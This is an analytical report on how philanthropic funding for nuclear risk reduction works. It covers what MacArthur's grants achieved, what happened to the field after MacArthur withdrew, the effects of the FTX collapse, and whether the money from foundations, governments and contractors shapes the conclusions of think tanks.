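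In 2018, Japan's atomic energy commission published a policy on the country's plutonium stockpile that included some of a grantee's specific recommendations. Former US officials confirmed that the grantee had been involved. This is good evidence that the grantee influenced the text, unless the officials who wrote it had reached the same recommendations on their own. It does not show that Japan later reduced its stockpile.

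### What MacArthur got for $100 million

These were among the clearest successes of a much larger programme, in which MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. MacArthur hired ORS Impact, which had evaluated the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear grants, to track the results.

MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing weapons-usable material and eliminate their stockpiles. It hoped the treaties, national policies and habits of restraint that limit nuclear risks (the "nuclear regime") would be stable by 2025, which would allow countries to negotiate an agreement on the material by 2030. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation put more money into protecting existing agreements but kept its long-term goals.

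The evaluators sorted results into three kinds. Palliative gains slow a decline, stabilising gains keep things as they are, and transformative gains make them better. Most of the results they found on treaties and diplomacy were palliative. One grantee said of the effort to save the Iran agreement (JCPOA) that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death".

MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear issues in Congress, nearly all in members' offices and split equally between the House and the Senate. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. However, senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a fellow, and Gienapp and colleagues could not tell whether the fellows had made the difference. Grantees also helped stop some bills, including new sanctions on Iran. Even so, nuclear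 issues made up less than 1 percent of members' public statements from 2016 to 2019. The number of members who often discussed them online rose from 17 to 27, but most of that group opposed the policies MacArthur favoured.

Grantees had good contacts in the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council, where officials used their work to understand treaties and prepare policy. They had much less success with the president's office, which made many of the important decisions. The administration distrusted the agreements MacArthur was trying to protect, and many senior posts stayed empty.

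The dialogues with Iranians and North Koreans sometimes carried unofficial messages and questions from the US government, and a representative of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, asked for one of the dialogues with Russians. But Gienapp and colleagues found that the dialogues had not made official talks more productive. Between 2018 and 2020 the United States left the Iran agreement, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty on observation flights.

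The clearest policy gains were on weapons-usable material, where grantees could work on one country's decision at a time. In Finland, for example, a grantee helped the nuclear regulator pilot a tamper-proof record of buried spent fuel. These gains were too small to affect world totals. Estimated stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tons in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, while plutonium rose from 505 tons to 520, but both changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Grantees also helped draft language for a treaty to end production of such material, but it never reached formal negotiations.

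Gienapp and colleagues concluded that MacArthur's approach worked in the short term, because research and meetings made officials better informed. They saw no clear path from better-informed officials to the goals for 2025 and 2030. The political setting may have been too hostile, the data too weak, or the plan faulty. They could not separate these explanations, since a faulty plan would have looked much like a sound one derailed by an election.

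They did find faults that MacArthur could have corrected. It had spread its grants over many subjects, and several grantees knew little about the overall strategy when they received their money. It also relied on informing officials and did not invest in public pressure. MacArthur decided to leave the field soon afterwards.

The harsh conclusions are credible, since a consultant has little to gain by telling a client that its plan is not working. The finding of palliative progress is harder to test, because almost any bad outcome could have been worse. To make it testable, MacArthur would have needed to predict, before making the grants, which agreements would fail without them and when. New START had expired by February 2026, so the goal of a stable regime by 2025 was not met.

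### What people in the field say

Onderco (2025) took a broader approach in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, asking people in the field what they thought they had achieved. He and a colleague, Robin Möser, did more than 40 interviews between 2022 and 2024 with campaigners, researchers, funders and former officials. Most were in Europe and North America, with some in Japan, Kazakhstan and several African countries. Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the study.

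Onderco answers "not really" to the question of whether such work directly reduces the risk of nuclear use. He is much more positive about its wider effects, such as building networks, introducing new ideas and bringing in people governments had ignored. For example, campaigners in Cameroon won a place in discussions of security policy, and victims of nuclear testing in Kazakhstan gained a larger audience for their stories.

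Respondents disagreed about what counts as impact. Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons pointed to its existence and to each new ratification. A German analyst cited a change in the terms of his country's debate, and some younger activists cited speaking at conferences. Americans who had worked for arms control with Russia or the agreement with Iran tended to judge themselves by whether those agreements survived, and were gloomier. Onderco complains that one analysis of impact multipliers used the word "impact" 28 times without defining it. Founders Pledge's guide names an ultimate goal, to minimise the expected damage from war, but nobody can measure progress towards it.

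These interviews are better evidence of what people in the field believe than of what they changed. The "not really" is a judgement, because Onderco had no measure of nuclear risk to compare with the spending. Still, many of the people he interviewed have spent their careers on this work and would have had good reason to claim a direct effect if they could point to one.

The wider benefits may be real, but a funder should decide in advance whether they are the purpose of a grant. Funders told Onderco that they were frustrated at failing to shift policy but pleased to have introduced new voices and partnerships. A foundation that sets out to change a policy, fails, and then counts the partnerships as its success can never learn that a grant did not work. By contrast, a grant meant to bring Kazakh victims into the debate can succeed even if it leads to no cuts in warheads.

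### Why prevention is hard to credit

Policy grants are hard to judge partly because the absence of war could be due to either a successful programme or good luck. Founders Pledge combined several estimates and put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, but stressed how unreliable such figures are. Suppose a programme cut that chance to 0.9 percent. The probability of ten years without a nuclear war would rise from 90.4 percent to 91.4 percent, so after a peaceful decade, a donor would still know almost nothing about whether the programme had worked. Yet if a nuclear war would kill 27 million people, the programme would save an average of 27,000 lives a year.

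Funders therefore have to look for earlier signs, such as a new law or a safer arsenal, and trust that these reduce the risk. Even where outcomes can be measured, a funder's share of the credit is uncertain. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use in the United States, where surveys count smokers every year. The foundation's evaluation estimated the reduction in smokers at between 5.3 million and 14.2 million, according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*.

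### How success stories mislead

Karnofsky looked for research on how often philanthropists' attempts to change policy succeed, and asked advocacy specialists whether any existed. He found no systematic study of a large number of attempts. He did find many claimed successes, though the biggest claims were generally the hardest to check.

A list of successes overstates the effect of grants even if every story on it is true. Imagine 100 research programmes like the one in the table, each costing $5 million and aimed at a different $500 million budget. Without grants, governments would have adopted 20 of the proposals, and with grants they adopt 25. The donors have spent $500 million to redirect $2.5 billion, or $5 for each dollar. But in a case study of any one adopted proposal, a $5 million grant will appear to have redirected $500 million, or $100 for each dollar. All 25 successful grantees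 can describe their meetings with officials and produce grateful quotations, and nobody can tell which 20 of them made no difference.

The same caution applies to Nunn-Lugar, the nuclear field's favourite success story. Founders Pledge's estimate of $50 per dollar is for a grant that is famous because a law followed. A donor considering a new grant would need to multiply that figure by the chance of another such success, which can't be estimated from this case alone.

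Funders need to judge failures just as carefully. Teles and Schmitt compare two long American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had years of research, broad coalitions and a great deal of money. Health reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and they think the difference may have been mainly luck. They advise funders to make many different bets, judge them together over a long period, and assess whether an organisation can adapt rather than whether one campaign won. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review is more optimistic about foundations' ability to assess individual campaigns systematically.

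Judging grants as a group works best for a foundation that makes many of them and is willing to wait for results. The nuclear consortium's first round had twelve grants, too few for luck to even out. To get a larger sample, several funders could pool their records, including those of grants that produced no results. Karnofsky considered a project of this kind, cataloguing the policy work of a representative set of foundations, but expected it to take a long time to produce useful estimates of the good done per dollar.

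## What happens when a large funder leaves

If a foundation is disappointed with its nuclear policy grants and stops making them, the organisations it drops have few other donors to turn to. From 2015 to 2018, at least 17 funders each gave $1 million or more a year, according to a MacArthur analysis that Gienapp and colleagues cite. MacArthur alone supplied between a third and a little over half of the total, depending on the estimate.

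### Why a small field is fragile

A think tank with ten specialists and a budget of $2 million might get $800,000 of it from one foundation. Most of the budget goes to salaries, so about four people would lose their jobs if the grant ended. The think tank could apply to other foundations, but it would be competing with every other organisation that had lost the same funder. Short grants make this worse, because a director with two years of funding cannot promise anyone a five-year job.

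MacArthur's grantees depended on it to very different degrees. Toma mapped nuclear grants from 2014 to 2020 and found that MacArthur supported some of the largest organisations and several with few other major funders. A large organisation can usually cut one programme, while a small one may have to close. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exit disruptive in the same article, *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

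The same article describes MacArthur's withdrawal from criminal justice reform, where it was also the largest funder. But MacArthur supplied only a quarter of that field's money, and the other big donors included the Ford Foundation and Arnold Ventures.

Specialists who leave the field may not come back. Someone who has spent fifteen years on Russian nuclear forces can find work in AI policy or with a defence contractor, and after a few years their contacts in government will have changed jobs too. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She based this on long experience and gave no figures for how many people had left after earlier funders withdrew.

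### The funders that left earlier

At least three large funders have left the nuclear field. The Ford Foundation turned to social justice and education after the Cold War. The W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved in 2001, when the family behind it divided the assets among new foundations. The Hewlett Foundation had set up its nuclear programme as a temporary initiative and made its last grants in 2014. None of them left mainly because its nuclear grants had failed, so good results might not have kept them.

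The field recovered easily from Hewlett's departure because MacArthur increased its own nuclear grants soon afterwards, and by 2016 it was the largest funder. When MacArthur left, no foundation of similar size was ready to replace its funding.

### Why MacArthur left

From 2015 MacArthur concentrated much of its money on four "Big Bets", each meant to transform a field within a limited time. One was a plan to stabilise the world's nuclear agreements by 2025 and negotiate an end to weapons-usable material by 2030. In late 2020 the foundation decided to end this bet earlier than planned, and it told grantees by email in February 2021.

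Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, explained that they "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available, a phrase from ORS Impact's 2020 evaluation.

This is a good reason to end the plan, but it doesn't explain why MacArthur left nuclear policy altogether. The evaluation covered one strategy, not the wider field, and MacArthur describes it as one of several inputs to the board's review. The foundation could have chosen a more modest nuclear programme, and it has not publicly explained why it didn't.

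Staff changes probably contributed. John Palfrey became president in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had worked on the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares, so the programme went into its review without its most experienced advocate. Palfrey has also said more generally that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot take on new subjects or grantees.

### The final $30 million

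MacArthur phased out its funding with about $30 million in final grants, which it called a capstone project. It planned to commit all the money by mid-2022 and finish paying it out by the end of 2023. ORS Impact then assessed the results. The table shows its ratings, from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). On ORS Impact's scale, "mixed" progress is better than "some". About $4 million went to grants outside the four groups in the table.

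| Purpose of the grants | Grantees | Amount | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | 10 | $12.8 million | Good |
| Bring in new people and organisations | 13 | $5.5 million | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 5 | $4.3 million | Some |
| Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 5 | $3.1 million | Some |

The "good" rating seems generous. All ten of the main organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere, but fewer than half had found any replacement funding, and most doubted that they could carry on as before. They most valued that MacArthur's money ran for several years and could be spent on anything.

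MacArthur's grants for newcomers paid to bring people into the field while the foundation was withdrawing much of the money that might later have employed them. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation gives no figure for how many left. Grantees also adopted 33 new policies on diversity and inclusion during these years, but hiring policies have little effect at organisations that cannot afford new staff.

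The other two groups had too little time. Two years is short for serious research on deterrence, and grantees and experts agreed that the theory had not fundamentally changed. Groups working on nuclear power got energy and security specialists talking, but the two sides still distrusted each other.

ORS Impact interviewed 68 people, about half of them from grantee organisations, between December 2022 and July 2024. The interviews ended only months after the last payments, so they are better evidence of what grantees feared than of what happened to them. Staff numbers and budgets at the 33 organisations in, say, 2027 would be better evidence of the effects.

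### How large was MacArthur's share?

People in the field usually say that MacArthur supplied either a third or 45 percent of private nuclear funding. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, a post by a member of Longview's staff, gives both ORS Impact's figure of 45 percent and the Peace and Security Funding Index's figure of 54 percent. The approximate amounts for MacArthur in the last two rows are the shares multiplied by the totals.

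| Measure | MacArthur | Whole field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, yearly average | $15 million | $47 million | 32% |
| ORS Impact, apparently 2018 | $36 million | $81 million | 45% |
| Funding Index, 2018 | $28 million | $51.9 million | 54% |

The figures of a third and 45 percent differ mostly because they cover different years. Toma averaged MacArthur's grants from 2014 to 2020. ORS Impact's data end in 2018, when MacArthur was giving far more than its average, partly because of how foundations date multi-year grants.

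The two figures for 2018 differ partly because they use different sources. Gienapp and colleagues explain that ORS Impact took MacArthur's grants from the foundation's own records and everyone else's from the Index, which relies on what funders report and leaves out anonymous donors. But ORS Impact's total also implies about $45 million from other funders, compared with $24 million in the Index figure that Longview used. ORS Impact may have used a later version of the data or a broader definition of nuclear work.

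The average is a better guide to what grantees stood to lose each year than the 2018 share, which shows how dependent the field was at its peak.

### A forecast that relied on one new donor

In June 2022 Toma forecast that the field would be about $5 million a year short once MacArthur's final grants ran out. She subtracted MacArthur's $15 million and added $10 million a year from Longview Philanthropy, which had started a nuclear programme in December 2021 in response to MacArthur's exit. She also listed what could make the forecast wrong, including changes in Longview's funding or the departure of other funders.

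Longview's plan was less firm than the forecast implied. In its post, Longview described grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially" and did not promise that amount every year. By then it had committed only $1.6 million, to the Council on Strategic Risks. It had also hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, to start full-time in September 2022. In December 2022, Longview changed the amount in the post to "now to be determined as we seek new funders".

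The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was very probably the cause. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded the Future Fund, a grantmaking body. Its staff resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Longview changed its post within weeks. It gave no reason, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that the Future Fund was going to provide about $10 million a year and that the collapse prevented this. Todd did not work for Longview, so a statement from Longview would be stronger evidence, but the dates fit and there is no obvious other explanation.

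Longview was left with about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023. Coefficient Giving did not fill the gap either, because it had raised its standard for new grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity. If Longview gave no more in 2024 than in 2023, and other funders gave the same as before, the shortfall was about $14.5 million a year, almost three times the forecast. Todd estimates that funding fell by $20 million, from $50 million to $30 million. Both figures are estimates because the yearly totals that Manifold reproduces stop at 2021, before the final grants ran out.

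Toma's arithmetic was sound and she was open about her assumptions, but the field had replaced an endowed foundation with a donor whose wealth depended on one young company. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had a similar problem two decades earlier, when Ted Turner's AOL shares collapsed.

### The consortium's partial recovery

In April 2025 Carnegie announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The consortium had $10.2 million to give away over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. Robichaud, who had lost most of his budget in 2022, told Axios that people might look back on this as the time the field "was revitalized".

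The sum is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie, a long-standing nuclear funder, supplied just under $3 million of the $5.44 million awarded in the first round, so at most about $2.5 million came from donors who might be replacing MacArthur.

Only 12 of the nearly 500 applications, about 2.4 percent, won awards. (Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026), from a Swedish funder that has since joined the consortium, puts the number of applications at more than 500.) The minimum request was $50,000, so applicants sought at least about $25 million in total, more than twice the consortium's entire budget. That total doesn't show how much good work went unfunded, because an open call attracts speculative proposals as well as strong ones, and a short concept note takes little effort to write.

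Carnegie Corporation of New York published an analysis of who had applied, what they proposed and how the consortium's members chose, and promised to use it to make the next round clearer and fairer. The new rules are more explicit. Carnegie's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) separates small grants of up to $200,000 from large ones of up to $1 million, which can last three years instead of two. It also lists what the consortium does not usually fund, such as public awareness campaigns with no clear route to decision-makers. Applications closed on 29 May 2026, with decisions due in "late fall/winter". The consortium had not announced any awards by early December.

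The consortium also offers a different kind of money. It pays for projects, and its second call warns that general capacity-building is unlikely to win. MacArthur's general support could pay the rent and keep a specialist employed between projects. MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* names six recipients of its grants for the field's main organisations. Only one of them, the Carnegie Endowment, won an award of its own in the consortium's first round, and Middlebury's institute in Monterey was a partner in another. (Harvard, which houses a third, received a grant directly from Carnegie at the same time.)

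A programme funded by a consortium should be less vulnerable than one with a single funder, because it can continue if one member leaves. That protection is limited here because Carnegie hosts the consortium and supplied more than half of the money for the first round. If Carnegie left, the other members would have to find a new host and replace its funding.

### Should a disappointed funder leave or stay?

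Leaving a failing programme frees money for other work. Staff at SoGive, which advises donors, said in a comment on Todd's article that they had asked several experts whether to fill the gap MacArthur left. Most said yes, though several of them worked for organisations that needed the money. A minority thought that MacArthur had good reason to leave, because it had spent heavily without enough effect, and that some "creative destruction" might make room for new ideas.

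The closing evaluation gives this view some support. The same people had led the field for decades, newcomers struggled to get established, and the main organisations tended to work separately. Toma, who wanted more money for the field, also complained that funders keep some favourite grantees on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to survive but too little to do good work.

The usual objection to a funder leaving is that the danger is growing. Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur was leaving at a bad time, when there were four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals to manage and American relations with both Russia and China were strained. Krepon had co-founded the Stimson Center, one of MacArthur's grantees, but his argument does not depend on that connection. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after MacArthur told grantees it was leaving.

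Greater danger makes a successful grant more valuable, but it can also make success less likely. The hostility between Washington and Moscow that raised the risk of war was also one reason MacArthur's dialogues produced no official talks. If the danger doubles and a grant's chance of working halves, the case for the grant is no stronger than before. A donor who wants to stay needs to show that useful work is still possible, such as keeping crisis channels open or preparing proposals for a later government.

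Grantees also objected to the timetable. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that people had been trying to end production of weapons-usable material since the 1960s, and that nobody should expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. Tierney pointed out that the world's arsenals had fallen from over 70,000 weapons to under 15,000 since the Reagan years. Kimball's argument is stronger. It suggests that MacArthur set a goal it could not have reached by 2030, then left because it was going to miss it. Tierney's numbers are right, but the end of the Cold War explains much of the fall, and the numbers don't show what grantees contributed.

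On this evidence, MacArthur was right to drop the plan, but it had a much weaker case for leaving the field. A programme of perhaps $5 million a year would have preserved the foundation's knowledge of the field and some of the organisations while it waited for better conditions. Palfrey has suggested that the foundation will return to peace and security in some form after 2026, in which case it may have to pay to rebuild expertise it once supported.

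### How to leave responsibly

MacArthur did several things well. It gave its grantees about three years to prepare, let many of them spend the final grants as they chose, spoke to other donors on their behalf, and published two unflattering evaluations. Bronson and others thanked it for this.

Its staff thought it should have made a concrete exit plan at the start and communicated it clearly. The Big Bets were always supposed to be temporary, yet Tierney said nobody he knew in the field had expected the nuclear one to close. A funder could state its planned exit date in the first grant agreement, along with the results that would lead it to stay longer or leave sooner.

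A gradual reduction is also easier for grantees to absorb than a sudden one. MacArthur cut its funding from about $15 million a year to about $10 million a year for three years, and then to nothing. It could have spread the same $30 million over four years as $12 million, $9 million, $6 million and $3 million. The largest final grants should go to the good organisations that depend most on the departing funder, which it can identify from its own files. If the grantees agree, it can share their names with the remaining donors.

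The FTX episode suggests that a departing funder should keep some money back until the replacement funding has arrived. If MacArthur kept to its schedule, it had committed the whole $30 million by mid-2022, several months before Longview's plan fell through. A reserve of $5 million would have let MacArthur respond.

Final grants can also help an organisation raise money that lasts. Chang and colleagues report that one grantee used its award to win matching funds from an individual donor, and that another proposed an endowment to pay for a nuclear policy fellowship permanently. An endowment needs conditions that somebody else can enforce, unlike those in Ford's agreement with Cornell.

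Some organisations will not survive, and a departing funder can pay for them to merge or close properly. Toma, who has closed a nonprofit herself, says this is difficult and few people do it. A closing grant could pay for redundancies, for moving unfinished research and staff to another institution, and for keeping the archive open to the public.

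## Whether funding shapes what experts say

When a foundation stops funding nuclear policy work, the organisations it supported may turn to governments or weapons companies for money. Critics say those funders influence what experts write, and some say the same of the foundations.

### Four ways money could matter

A funder can put direct pressure on an analyst by demanding changes to a draft or cancelling a project. Correspondence is the best evidence of such pressure. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for a private report on the Missile Technology Control Regime. This informal arrangement between states had made it harder for the United Arab Emirates to import drones. In leaked emails, the think tank's chief executive asked the Emirati ambassador whether the proposal was "what you had in mind", and the ambassador later praised the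 finished study. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, which recounts the case, adds that the United States announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones in 2020. The emails show that the ambassador had a say in what the report would examine, but not that he dictated its conclusions or that it led to the sale.

An analyst may also drop a conclusion without being asked, because a funder might dislike it. Self-censorship leaves few records, so most of the evidence comes from confidential interviews. More convincing evidence would come from comparing what the same person wrote before and after a funder began supporting their work, or before and after they left for a job that did not depend on that funder.

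Funders influence which topics experts study by paying for work on some and not others. A researcher could detect this by checking whether a think tank drops a subject when its funder loses interest, even though the subject still matters to governments.

Selection is the hardest form of influence to detect. If a funder supports people who already agree with it, they can write what they believe and truthfully say that nobody has pressed them. Evidence would have to come from records of who applied for jobs and grants and who got them. Think tanks often answer questions about money by saying that their analysts are sincere. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, accepted this at a panel in February 2025, but said that funders' expectations still affect which analysts get hired (transcript, Quincy Institute, *Think Tank Funding in America*, 2025).

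### The study of 45 think tanks

The main study of this problem in the nuclear field is *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), by Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland. They checked whether 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security acknowledged funding from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. They also interviewed current and former think tank analysts and people who manage grants for funders.

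Egeland and Pelopidas report in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary for general readers, that all 45 think tanks had taken money from such companies, such governments or both. The finding is less damning because the definition of such governments seems to include allies that rely on American nuclear weapons as well as the nuclear-armed states. If so, a small grant from the Dutch foreign ministry would count, as would Norway's early support for ICAN, the campaign behind the ban treaty, since Norway belongs to NATO.

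The interviews are more informative. One analyst said that an entire project was cancelled after a major funder intervened. Another said that a government under the American nuclear umbrella had bankrupted a think tank by abruptly withdrawing its money, "unquestionably" because of the think tank's critical work on deterrence. At another think tank, managers told analysts to write about terrorists instead of government militarism, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*.

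Egeland and Pelopidas found censorship rare and self-censorship common. Most of the analysts in the study admitted to censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems said it gave to think tanks to improve its brand and hoped they would hesitate to harm its interests, but the manager was "not that interested" in their research. This is the strongest testimony in the study because the manager had nothing to gain from giving it, though it may not apply to other companies.

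The study cannot show how much the money changed what think tanks published. All 45 took money from these sources, so the researchers had no think tanks without such funding to compare them with. Most think tanks do not disclose exact amounts, so the researchers also could not check whether those that depended more on this money were less critical of deterrence. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and the government that withdrew its funding might give a different reason. Some analysts reject disarmament because they think it would make war more likely, and would reject it whoever paid them.

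Egeland and Pelopidas say in their summary that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and worry mainly about the combined effect on the field. But Responsible Statecraft quotes their paper as advising people to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations". The interviews support the worry about the field, but they are not enough to justify dismissing the work of whole institutions, some of which get only a small part of their budget from these funders.

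### Did foundations serve American power?

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar makes a similar case against foundations in *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), a history of the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations since the 1930s. According to *The Power Elite*, Sackley's 2014 review of the book, Parmar argues that the foundations belonged to a narrow East Coast foreign policy establishment and helped turn educated Americans against isolationism before and during the Second World War. He says that after the war they built international networks of scholars and officials that won foreign elites over to Washington's view of the world.

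Parmar's theory comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that ruling groups keep power partly by shaping the ideas a society takes for granted. On this view, a foundation can influence ideas without censoring anyone. One foundation paid for foreign intellectuals to attend events such as Henry Kissinger's summer seminar at Harvard, where they could criticise the United States freely. The historian Sackley finds this part of Parmar's book persuasive because the open discussion was itself a subtle form of influence.

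She is less convinced by the rest. Historians already knew that foundation trustees and foreign policy officials came from the same schools and law firms, and she says Parmar treats the foundations' outlook as if it had barely changed in seventy years. Chile is a difficult case for the book. Ford supported centre-left economists there for more than a decade, but after the 1973 coup the new regime persecuted them and put free-market economists trained at the University of Chicago in charge. Ford then tried to find jobs abroad for the economists it had supported. Parmar sees this as an elite protecting its network, but it could equally show that Ford and the new regime no longer wanted the same things.

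William Inboden, a historian of foreign policy, criticizes Parmar's book from the right in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Conspiracy Philanthropy*. He agrees that the foundations worked with the government to extend America's role in the world, but thinks most people would approve. He says Parmar offers no evidence that American power did harm and leaves out the threats from Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union that motivated much of this work. Inboden discloses that he is a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, one of the institutions Parmar writes about.

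Both reviewers mention Ford's grants to the World Social Forum, a gathering of opponents of globalisation. Parmar reads the grants as an attempt to blunt the forum's criticism. That may be right, but if grants to both supporters and critics of American power count as evidence for the theory, no grant could count against it.

The early history of nuclear funding fits Parmar's first claim well, since McGeorge Bundy had been a dean at Harvard before Ford gave the university the largest of its arms control grants. But Ford also funded Cornell's more critical centre.

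### The "nonproliferation complex"

Craig and Ruzicka apply a similar criticism to nuclear policy in *Who's in, who's out?* (2012) and develop it in an academic article the following year. They use "nonproliferation complex" for the government agencies, think tanks, university centres, campaign groups and foundations that work to reduce nuclear danger. In their view, these organisations have given up on disarming the great powers and direct attention to small states that might want a bomb.

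Craig and Ruzicka's argument starts with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Disarmament was unachievable during the Cold War, so organisations in the field worked on stopping the spread of weapons and limiting the superpowers' arsenals. In 1995, when the treaty was due to expire or be renewed, non-nuclear states could have made renewal depend on disarmament. The organisations instead supported extending the treaty indefinitely, and Craig and Ruzicka think money was a large part of the reason. They argue that without the treaty these organisations would have lost their purpose and their main case for funding, which came from sources including nuclear-armed governments and foundations "averse to backing anything controversial".

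Craig and Ruzicka blame the nonproliferation complex for three results. Fear of proliferation gave the United States a respectable reason to invade Iraq in 2003. The nuclear powers' failure to disarm made other countries cynical about the Nonproliferation Treaty. And more radical ideas, such as world government or simply accepting that more states will get the bomb, lost their place in the debate. They also point out that no prominent figure in the field condemned the $85 billion for American nuclear weapons that helped win Senate approval of New START.

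The silence about the $85 billion is good evidence that groups compromised, but they may have done so to save the treaty rather than to please funders. The events of 1995 can also be explained without funders' influence, because people who sincerely believed that more states would build bombs without the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have wanted to extend it regardless of their grants. The academic article itself cites experts who had been making that argument for years.

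Foundation-funded groups have worked on US nuclear activities as well as other countries' weapons. MacArthur's grantees fought an American plutonium plant and pressed the US Navy to study safer fuel. In 2015 several Ploughshares grantees used the danger of an Iranian bomb to argue for a negotiated agreement rather than an attack.

Foundations have also paid for direct criticism of nuclear weapons and deterrence. A former grantee told the MacArthur Foundation that its early research and writing grants went to activists who had led the nuclear freeze movement, among others. The John Merck Fund supported the institute of Randall Forsberg, who proposed the freeze, from 1986, according to the fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*. Joan Kroc, the McDonald's heiress, spent millions on disarmament advocacy in 1985, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *give peace a grant*. MacArthur also helped develop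 a Cold War history project that drew attention to "the failures of deterrence", according to its *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*.

Most of these examples date from the 1980s, though, and Craig and Ruzicka write mainly about what happened afterwards. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, fits their account. Its director told The Nation that more than half of its funding in the early 1980s was for work on foreign and military policy, and that less than 10 percent now comes from peace and security funders.

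MacArthur's later record is mixed. In 2015 two scholars, Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher, asked it to continue a project on abolishing nuclear weapons that Carnegie Corporation of New York had first funded. By their account, MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject from disarmament to "nuclear stability at low numbers". In 2021 MacArthur made challenging deterrence theory one of the purposes of its final grants. But it placed its new research network on rethinking deterrence at Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which it had supported since 1987 and which had worked mainly within that theory. Foundations have therefore funded dissent, but less than their 1980s grants would suggest, and often through institutions they already knew.

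### Comparing the three kinds of money

In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a less militarised American foreign policy and publishes Responsible Statecraft, began tracking the money think tanks receive from governments and Pentagon contractors. It started with 50 leading American think tanks and now covers 75. The table compares a yearly average for the original 50 with the latest figures, from Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

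| Source of money | Yearly average, 2019–2023 (50 think tanks) | 2024 (75 think tanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | $22 million | more than $25 million |
| Pentagon contractors | $7 million | $7 million |
| US government, excluding the RAND Corporation | about $18 million | not announced |

These are minimum figures. Many think tanks report donations in ranges, and the tracker counts the bottom of each range. About 40 percent of the 75 disclose no donors. The money also pays for work on every part of foreign policy, so only some of it concerns nuclear weapons.

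Contractors have the clearest financial interest. According to ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026), at least 25 companies earned $38 billion or more from nuclear weapons work in 2025. Northrop Grumman earned about $3.2 billion of that, and it gave think tanks $1.1 million, the most of any contractor in Quincy's 2024 figures. That is roughly 35 cents for every $1,000 of a year's nuclear income, which a company can easily afford even if the donations have little effect. The companies on ICAN's list spent far more on lobbyists, over $138 million in France and the United States, which suggests that think tanks are not their main route to influence.

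Governments give more than contractors do, and their interests vary. Some want a particular arms sale, while others, like Norway, have paid for both research and disarmament campaigns. Officials can also offer analysts access and information, which a think tank may value as much as the grant. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report on Iran policy. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. The head of the centre responsible for the report said that companies and governments often gave opinions this way, but foundations "don't really weigh in like that".

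Foundations usually have no sales to protect, but they have policy goals, and a grantee who doubts those goals may keep quiet. ORS Impact's doubts about how candid Hewlett's grantees were suggest the same fear of losing the next grant that analysts described to Egeland and Pelopidas. Quincy's tracker leaves out foundations and individual donors because, Quincy says, it lacked the resources to include them. The omission is convenient for Quincy, which started in 2019 with money from the foundations of George Soros and Charles Koch.

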